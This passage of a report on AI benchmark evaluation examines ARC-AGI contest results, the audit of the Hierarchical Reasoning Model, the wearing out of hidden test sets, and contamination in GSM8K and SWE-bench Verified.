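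The NVARC team won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent on the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC built on the ARChitects' method and made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. Unlike the 2024 entrants, its developers could study public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so some of the recovery in scores probably came from people learning what the new puzzles were like.

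One year later the contest was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25. (A separate contest that year used interactive games.) For one high-ranking entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open language model with 176 billion parameters to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another step inspects and revises their answers. This system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. It relies mainly on a general model that can write code, whereas icecuber relied on a library made for ARC. Even so, Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the score still reflects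 a good deal of the developer's work.

### The audit of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model had only 27 million parameters, compared with billions in a language model, and Sapient reported a score of 41 percent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Sapient credited a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out details. The paper attracted millions of views online, and ARC Prize decided to test the model on hidden tasks and then examine its components.

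ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task, and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The nine-point drop from the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 was at the high end of the normal range, but the public set was somewhat easier to begin with. A model that had merely fitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10 percent or less, so on this evidence Sapient's claim was sound.

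The explanation for the score held up less well. When the auditors replaced the two modules with a transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original, without any tuning. An outer loop, in which the model feeds its draft answer back into itself and revises it, mattered far more, though the paper had barely discussed it. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with many passes scored more than 15 points higher even when it was allowed only one pass during the test.

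The auditors then examined HRM's training data, which consisted of the worked examples from 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which HRM would be scored. Training on the evaluation tasks' worked examples was legitimate, because a solver is supposed to see them and the data did not include the answers to the test grids. To test whether HRM had learned general ideas from the other 560 tasks, the auditors removed those tasks and trained it only on the worked examples of the evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31 percent, so about three quarters of its original score did not depend on the other tasks.

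HRM also receives its tasks in an unusual form. Its input is a single grid plus an identifier, a code for the task and for any rotation or recolouring, so it never receives the worked examples and the test grid together. During training it learns to associate each identifier with a transformation, which it then applies at test time. A new puzzle has no identifier that HRM has learned, so HRM can't solve it until someone retrains the model with that puzzle's examples included. For the hidden tasks, ARC Prize therefore had to run training and testing together, which took more than nine hours.

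Sapient's researchers told the auditors that they had also tried showing the model the worked examples directly. They said that this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but that identifiers did better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

### Smaller models and further tests

A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won first prize for the best paper in 2025.

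Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to check the claim. The full system, including a vote, solved 40 percent of the public evaluation tasks. For the vote, the program transforms each puzzle in 1,000 ways, solves every version and submits the most common answer. With one attempt and no vote, it solved 29.25 percent. The repeated revision that gives the model its name added little at test time, since accuracy was already 38.25 percent after the first step and about 40 percent after the rest.

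They also gave TRM wrong or blank identifiers, and its score fell to zero. They compare TRM to a lookup table in which the identifier retrieves a stored program. The zero score is what one should expect, because the identifier is TRM's only source of information about the rule. A person who saw a test grid without any worked examples would do no better. The test confirms how TRM stores what it has learned about a task, but it doesn't show whether the learning was shallow.

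*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) provides a better test of that by examining whether TRM carries anything over to new tasks. TRM's full training needs roughly 32 times the computing power that the 2025 contest allowed, so McGovern trained a copy on public tasks beforehand and then, during the contest, trained it briefly on the worked examples of the hidden tasks. It scored 6.67 percent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The earlier training helped, so some of what the network learned from old tasks was useful for new ones. But when McGovern froze the network and trained only the new identifiers, the score on held-out tasks was near zero. If the network had already contained a general set of tools, learning which ones to use for each task might have been enough.

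### Learners or narrow solvers

ARC Prize interprets HRM as a form of test-time training that starts from scratch. On this view, such a system deserves credit for learning because it gets a few examples of a rule its developers have never seen and ends up with weights that carry out the rule. By contrast, Sanghi and Dowe typed in every rule their IQ-test program used. The strongest support comes from CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle, with no other data, and still solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Its information about a rule can come only from that puzzle or from the network's design.

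A sceptic would question how much the designers contribute. HRM and TRM train on rotated and recoloured copies of tasks because their developers know that these changes usually leave an ARC rule intact. The copies mattered a lot for HRM, although 300 per task worked nearly as well as the 1,000 in the original paper. The developers also know that the answer is always a grid and that the tasks draw on the same small set of ideas. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* lists as an attraction of the benchmark that every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. Vakde's small transformer, trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, matched HRM and TRM on the public tasks.

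Programs without a neural network can also solve some ARC tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe one that searches for short programs with the help of hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. They take this as evidence that symbolic reasoning can show "non-trivial fluid intelligence". It is also evidence that a program made for coloured grids can match the third-placed entry of 2025 for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. To show that the approach was more general, they built a second version that finds differential equations in data.

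Both readings can be true, because they concern different ranges of tasks. On small coloured grids, these systems do acquire rules that nobody gave them. The contest does not measure whether they could acquire anything else, and most of them cannot accept another kind of input. Chollet's formula averages over a scope of tasks. Here the developers know that scope well, and a high value over it is little evidence of a high value over a wider one. The organizers partly acknowledged this in their paper prizes, where one of the six judging criteria was whether the method would work on problems outside the competition.

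### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A hidden set also loses value through use, even if nobody sees the tasks. All four contests from 2020 to 2024 scored entries on the same 100 private tasks and reported the results to entrants while the contest was running. Chollet and his co-organizers estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores. Each score reveals a little about the tasks. For example, if a team adds a routine for diagonal lines and its score rises from 30 to 31, it learns that a hidden task probably involves diagonal lines and keeps the routine. After thousands of such steps, programs may fit those 100 tasks better than they fit ARC puzzles in general.

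Luck produces a similar effect without any learning. Imagine many entries that are all equally able, each with a 40 percent chance of solving any given task, independently of the others. An entry's score on 100 tasks will average 40, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 4.9 \text{ points.}$$

The best score in a large group lies several standard deviations above the average:

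| Number of equally able entries | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 100 | about 52 |
| 1,000 | about 56 |
| 10,000 | about 59 |

The leader of 1,000 such entries would appear 16 points better than the rest, but its expected score on fresh tasks would still be 40. This example exaggerates the problem, because real tasks differ in difficulty and entries resemble each other. If every entry solves the same 30 easy tasks, none solves the 50 hardest, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining 20, the average is still 40 but the best of 1,000 scores about 47. That seven-point difference is still larger than the gap between second and fifth place in 2024.

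The organizers' figures suggest that the damage to ARC-AGI-1 was small. If the ARChitects had tuned their program to the reused private set, it should have done worse on the semi-private set, which was new in 2024. It scored 53.5 percent on the private set and 56 percent on the semi-private set. Icecuber's program scored 20 and 17 percent. Neither did much worse on the new set, though this is weak evidence because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Similarly, research on other Kaggle contests found that rankings on the leaderboard visible during a contest were a good guide to rankings on data held back until the end.

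From 2025, entrants saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, and the organizers chose the winners by scoring entries once on the private tasks at the end. The organizers also matched the sets of ARC-AGI-2 for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Scoring only once keeps entrants from learning about the private tasks through feedback, but luck can still affect who wins. If ten teams with a true ability of 40 percent each took the 120 private tasks once, the top score would be about 47 percent on average.

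### When a score counts as verified

Outside the contest, developers are free to report their own scores on the public tasks. ARC Prize checks a few of the most remarkable claims by running the code on semi-private tasks and comparing the two scores. Under its testing policy, it accepts a result if the scores differ by at most 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor. The limits differ because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1, about as hard in ARC-AGI-2 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. A run may cost at most $10,000. Staff also read the code to make sure that it follows the rules and does not record the tasks or send them to unknown services, but they do not object to code built for ARC.

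HRM stayed within ARC-AGI-1's 10-point limit on the gap between public and semi-private scores by one point. Icecuber's program would have failed with a 22-point gap, scoring 39 percent on the public tasks and 17 percent on the semi-private ones. The organizers already defined overfit scores by the same limit in 2024, yet the second-place entry on that year's leaderboard scored 62.8 percent on public tasks and 47.5 percent on semi-private ones.

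The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict for sets of this size. If a system had exactly a 50 percent chance of solving each task in both sets of 120, its two scores would differ by more than 3 points about two times in three by chance alone. Real systems vary less, because they solve some tasks reliably and never solve others, but an honest entry could still exceed the limit. A small gap also doesn't rule out preparation for the ARC format, which helps equally on public and hidden tasks.

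### Are contests the soundest way to test AI?

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) at Kaggle argue that contests of this kind should be the standard for the whole field. They start from a view of generalization close to Chollet's. If test problems have to be new, the greatest danger is that they leak. They propose to treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Fixed public benchmarks fail this rule immediately, but a contest can pass because thousands of teams face the same new tasks at the same time, on a computer without internet access.

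They support the case with examples of how easily tests leak. In a contest about detecting signals from space, the organizers prepared the files one category at a time and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could work out the answers from the file dates. With thousands of rivals looking for an advantage, someone usually finds and reports such a flaw quickly.

They also answer some objections, including that a deadline might shut out good ideas. They reply that combining a contest's entries gives little or no improvement over the best one, so the entrants must have found nearly everything there was to find. ARC's results fit this claim poorly. In 2020 the best entry solved 20 percent of the private tasks, while all the entries together solved 49 percent. In 2026 Case and Danger added their program to NVARC's winning system from the year before, and the combination scored 31.53 percent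 on the contest leaderboard.

ARC's record also falls short of the standard in places. The private set of ARC-AGI-1 was new to everyone only in 2020, and under the rule Sculley and colleagues propose, the semi-private set counts as leaked from its first use on a commercial model. The ARC contests do prevent programs from sending the tasks back to their developers, and they make the winning code public, so anyone can see how much of it is specific to ARC. Preventing leaks this way requires running each program offline, but the companies with the strongest models do not hand over their weights for this, so ARC Prize has to test those models over the internet, on the semi-private tasks.

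## Frontier models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, and how a hidden test set loses value

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, had scored 5 percent. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, but he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

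OpenAI's o3 tried each puzzle six times in the cheaper run and 1,024 times in the expensive one. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell inferred from this that it submitted its most frequent answer. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost and has since revised its figures. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives an original figure of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later estimated that the semi-private tasks cost $26 each in the cheaper run and $4,560 each in the expensive one, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

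### The argument over o3's training

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the tested version on 300 tasks, 75 percent of the public training set. ARC Prize labelled the result "tuned" and said it could not tell how much this training had helped because it had not tested a version without it.

Mitchell thought that training o3 on ARC puzzles went against the idea of the benchmark. As she understood Chollet's original paper, a solver should need little or no such training. She asked whether o3 would have done as well without it. Other critics objected to the comparison with earlier language models, which were not labelled as having had this training. Scores are hard to compare when only one system has practised on the test's public examples.

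One defense of OpenAI is that ARC Prize publishes the training tasks for test-takers to train on. Chollet and colleagues describe them as a way to expose test-takers to all the basic notions that the hidden tasks require. OpenAI staff said that the 300 tasks o3 trained on were a tiny fraction of its training data and that they had not fine-tuned the final model for ARC. The same year's contest winners had trained on far more ARC-like material. o3 therefore had less ARC-specific preparation than the contest programs it beat, and probably more than GPT-4o.

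The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although its training data probably included some from the web. It scored 41 percent on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. The drop from 76 percent does not measure the effect of training on the 300 tasks, because the two models differed in other ways too. The released model was smaller, according to The Decoder, and it used less computing power and handled images as well as text. At the medium setting it also returned no answer to seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Isolating the effect of the training would require testing a version of the preview model that had not been trained on the 300 tasks, and neither of ARC Prize's two reports includes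 such a test.

### From 3 percent to 90 on ARC-AGI-2

The released o3 solved almost none of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, but later models improved quickly. The late-2025 figures below come from Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize (2025) and, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The March 2026 score comes from IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog, and the July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

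| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | about $31 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | not given |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 90.4% | not given |

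The top scores are well above what an ordinary person gets. At least two human testers solved each task, but not the same two each time. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from ARC Prize's published chart that the average tester solved at most 53 percent of the tasks.

Poetiq, the company behind the 54 percent score, wrote a harness for Gemini 3 Pro rather than training a model. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes the harness as a loop in which the system generates an answer, criticizes it, refines it and verifies it. ARC suits such a loop because a harness can check a proposed rule against the worked examples before it submits an answer.

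Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points and multiplied its cost per task by about 38. More computing power probably explains part of the gain, but Google's Deep Think mode scored nine points lower than the harness at more than twice the cost, so Poetiq's developers seem to have contributed something beyond a larger budget. Poetiq also reported that the harness brought Claude Opus 4.5 to about the same accuracy, at around $60 per task.

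It is less clear how much of this contribution was specific to ARC. Chollet and colleagues describe the harnesses of the time as domain-specific. Aigazine reports that Poetiq's system scored 61 percent on the public tasks, seven points above its verified score, which may indicate some fitting to those tasks. If both runs used the same configuration, the gap would exceed ARC Prize's current three-point limit.

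ARC Prize created a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", for systems of this kind, so readers can compare how a model performs alone and with another company's software around it. But whether a system belongs in this category depends more on who runs the software than on what the software does. Chollet and colleagues expect providers to build general versions of these refinement loops into their own services, where outside testers couldn't separate a loop's contribution from the model's.

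### Overfitting to tasks the model has never seen

Poetiq published its code, so anyone can check what its developers built in. The training data of frontier models are private. ARC Prize suspects that these data contain a form of preparation that requires neither a harness nor a leak of the hidden tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the benchmark, outlines how a developer could do it:

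1. The developer asks a model to invent new tasks like the public ones. From the puzzle in which a coloured cell fills its row, it might make one in which cells fill columns, and another in which they spread until they hit a wall.
2. The model tries to solve the new tasks and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy for ARC grids.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers.
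5. The improved model invents and solves more tasks, and the cycle repeats, if necessary for millions of tasks.

The model learns lines of reasoning that work for nearly every sort of puzzle the benchmark might contain. It then has little left to work out when given a hidden puzzle, even though it was never trained on the hidden tasks.

A simplified calculation shows how much the number of tasks matters. Suppose that every puzzle combines three of 200 basic ideas, which allows 1,313,400 combinations. If a developer generates N puzzles at random, the expected share of combinations that come up at least once is approximately

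$$1 - e^{-N/1{,}313{,}400}$$

The 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 would cover at most 0.06 percent of the combinations. A million generated puzzles would cover 53 percent, and five million would cover 98 percent, so almost every hidden task would be a variation on something the model had practised. Real puzzles are less regular than this, and designers can always think of ideas beyond the 200. But the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 are designed to match closely, and the more alike they are, the better practice on one prepares a model for the other.

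Unlike ordinary overfitting, dense coverage does not lower the score on hidden tasks of the same kind, and it shows only when the model is tested on a different kind of problem. In Chollet's formula, the developer has raised the experience term so far that the hidden tasks have little generalization difficulty left.

Such a model may still be able to reason. ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from their training data, and it considers dense coverage a threat for that reason. A model that could only recall exact answers would gain little from practising on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think that current reasoning models are reliable in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check their answers. Coloured-grid puzzles now meet both conditions, so a high ARC score is better evidence about other fields that do,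 such as programming, than about fields where models have little background knowledge or a program can't check their answers.

### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

ARC Prize believes that this has happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its published evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt presents the grids as digits and mentions neither the benchmark nor any colours. Gemini nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid," which matches the colours ARC assigns to 3 and 6. Someone who knew the ten colours but guessed which digit each stood for would get both of these right one time in 90. Gemini had almost certainly learned the colour code in training and recognized the format from the grids alone.

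Gemini could have learned about ARC through ordinary contamination, because the web is full of ARC tasks, papers, contest programs and discussions. Its remark is consistent with accidental exposure, deliberate training on the public tasks, or practice on millions of synthetic ones. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that "we cannot tell" whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional, and Chollet and colleagues could not say how much the overfitting raised the scores.

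Other evidence is mixed. TBPN Digest's interview summary *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 failed dozens of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks with obvious mistakes. Thorough practice on such puzzles should have removed many of those mistakes, although a model may also misread a grid even when it knows the rule.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Practice could explain this by reducing the need to work out each rule during the test. But Astra also did much better on other puzzles in the same set of tests, including ones about chains of look-ups and cause and effect, so a general improvement would explain the result equally well.

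In 2024, Mitchell suggested a more informative test, in which researchers change a puzzle slightly, or use the same concept outside ARC, and see whether the system still succeeds. She mentioned an agent that had learned the Atari game Breakout and played far worse after researchers moved its paddle up by a few pixels. For ARC, a tester could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols or express the same rule without a grid. If a model's success came mainly from practice on ARC-style grids, its score should fall much more than a person's. ARC Prize's testing policy does not include such a test.

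### ARC Prize's dealings with model providers

To guard against leaks and overfitting, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks that pass through its servers during a test. ARC Prize also refuses to serve as a development tool, so companies should not expect to retest a model repeatedly as they adjust it. This limits the kind of feedback that contest entrants received from thousands of scores. Neither measure could prevent or detect dense coverage, because a developer needs only the public tasks to achieve it.

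ARC Prize accepts commercial APIs on its main leaderboard only if they bring in more than $10 million a month. It argues that companies of this size are under commercial pressure to make models that generalize. A customer who pays for programming help has no use for a model that is good only at coloured grids. However, a company can add puzzle practice to a very large training run without neglecting programming, so its customers would have no reason to complain. Companies also have a commercial reason to do well on ARC. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025. The revenue threshold may keep out small firms that build a model only to top the leaderboard, but it gives no information about how a large firm trained its model.

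ARC Prize also tracks the gap between models' scores on the public tasks and on the hidden, semi-private ones. It expects models to score higher on the public tasks because anyone can train on them. If the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have leaked or models may have overfitted to them. The gap has narrowed on ARC-AGI-1. In its cheaper run, the o3 preview scored 82.8 percent on the public tasks, seven points more than on the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5 at its Max setting missed five of the 400 public tasks and scored 97.5 percent on the hidden ones, a gap of about one point.

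But any gap must shrink as both scores approach 100, and the failure rates don't show the same narrowing: o3 failed about 1.4 times as often on hidden tasks as on public ones, and Opus 5 failed twice as often, though it failed very few tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 missed six of the 120 public tasks, for a public score of 95 percent and a gap of about five points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size between two sets of 120 tasks.

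Even with larger test sets, the gap between public and hidden scores would be a poor way to detect dense training coverage, because practice on generated puzzles should raise both scores together, as should a real improvement in reasoning. Comparing the scores is better suited to detecting memorized public answers or leaked hidden ones.

If ARC Prize suspects that a company has targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated a result, it can also investigate, remove the score, announce the removal, and bar the company from future tests. To act against dense coverage, it would need evidence about training data, which the policy does not require providers to disclose. It would also have to decide whether anyone had broken a rule, given that it publishes training tasks for developers and has awarded contest prizes to teams that openly trained on synthetic puzzles.

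ARC Prize announced in November 2025 that five AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, so it would sometimes be judging its own donors. It gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no say in testing, and staff with a personal interest in a lab must withdraw from decisions about that lab. An academic panel, which includes Mitchell, reviews the testing methods but not every individual result.

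The last defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. This has the best chance of exposing dense coverage, because the new version can include puzzles that nobody has practised. The released o3 scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which shows how large the effect of a new version can be, even with the same grid format. But ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, who take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. To measure overfitting separately, ARC Prize would need a new set with different content but the same difficulty.

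Models have also reached high scores sooner on each new version. On ARC-AGI-1 this took five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Claude Opus 5 passed 90 percent on it 16 months later. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, and about six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in one of its two official test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By then ARC Prize had concluded that new hidden tasks are not enough if they resemble the published ones, and had designed the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ in kind from the public games.

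## Public tests of mathematics and coding, and their fresh or private versions

ARC Prize has kept some of its tasks hidden from the start. The makers of the best-known tests of mathematics and programming posted theirs online, usually with the answers, and developers later trained models on much of the internet. To find out what high scores on these tests show, researchers have written fresh tests that match the old ones and built others from code and problems that developers are less likely to have seen.

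### A school arithmetic test written twice

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems in school arithmetic, which OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024, developers were reporting scores above 95 percent. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of this performance came from training on the test problems. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training and test data, and paid people to write a second version, GSM1k, which they kept private.

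The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so they took some trouble to match them:

1. Each writer read three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The team chose these numbers to reproduce the original mix of short and long problems. Writers could not use language models.
2. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer. The team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed, which cut 2,108 problems to 1,419. A quality audit cut them to 1,375.
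3. Language models do worse with large numbers, so the team dropped more problems until the answers in the two sets were of similar size. This left 1,205.

People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. The team also tested two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. That check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in either set.

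The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | −4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

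Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's lost points on the new problems at almost every size, while the scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely changed. With about 1,200 new problems, chance can produce a difference of two or three points. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. DeepSeek's mathematics model did 3.1 points better on the new problems with the standard prompt and 6.4 points worse with another. A consistent pattern across a family of models is therefore better evidence than any single result.

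Zhang and colleagues then examined whether the models with the largest drops had memorized the old problems. For each model they calculated how readily it would generate the text of the GSM8K test:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text, given the text before it, and c is the number of characters. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

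Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the old problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it on synthetic data about correct reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these data carried information about GSM8K's solutions without containing the problems. The Llemma models' training data, which are public, included a few GSM8K problems, but the models scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Developers can also inflate a score without a leak, by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model did best on it.

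Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models' scores dropped little either because their developers kept test problems out of the training data more carefully, or because the models may reason well enough that having seen the old problems makes little difference. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. Even models with large drops could do arithmetic, such as Phi-2, which lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

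### Bug fixes that models may have seen

GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem in the final set, though its problems need only the four basic arithmetic operations. Realistic programming tasks are much more expensive to write, so benchmark designers usually take them from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Of these tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

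In each task, a model receives a report of a real problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes the tests programmers wrote for the real fix, without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version.

The answers to these tasks leak even when no one copies the benchmark. Every later version of a project contains the fix, and the project's release notes and discussions often describe it. A developer who trains a model on public code will therefore train it on many of the answers.

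In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many had tests that required details not given in the task. In one, a change could pass only if it included a function named "get_annotation", although programmers could fix the problem without it.

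OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. A model that failed them all could score at most 83.6 percent. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, says Anthropic was reporting 95 percent for Claude Fable 5 by September 2026. A model with that score fails 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The model may have guessed what the tests required, and OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly, but training on the original fixes would also produce this result.

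OpenAI found signs of such training in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django closely might know that too, so knowing it could count as either expertise or a leaked answer.

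OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, to find out how much of the fix they could recall. It published an example from each model, and they differ in strength:

- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifying code. It wrote out the description and the corrected line of code, which is hard to explain except by memory.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the part of the code that the fix removed. But that comment was in the project before the fix, so Claude could have learned it from ordinary public code.
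- GPT-5.2 received most of a one-sentence description and produced the right condition, but placed it too early in the function. There it would block logins that supply the username under a different label. A good programmer could have worked out the condition from the hint.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks on which models recalled the fix, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it. The researchers revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece, without any code, and experts checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. For every model, they found evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks. On more than 18 percent, the model could recall the contents of the fix or its tests.

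To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the problem reports, reordering and rewriting some code, and renaming files and functions, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The software still worked the same way and had the same bug. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The largest fall was for a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage. Most of the effect came from the new names. Rewording the reports alone made no difference for two of the three models they tried it on.

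New names could also make unfamiliar code harder to understand. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. It solved 19 of them both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence. The disguise increased it by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because the model had to find its way around the code, but by only 8 percent on the new tasks. Familiarity with the old projects had evidently saved the model a lot of searching. The control does not establish whether the model had memorized particular fixes or knew the projects well.

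### Restrictive licences and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, also at Scale AI, tried to prevent leaks by choosing code that developers would avoid or could not get. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open projects.
- The held-out set has 858 similar tasks from 12 other open projects. Scale keeps it private to check for overfitting.
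- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code.

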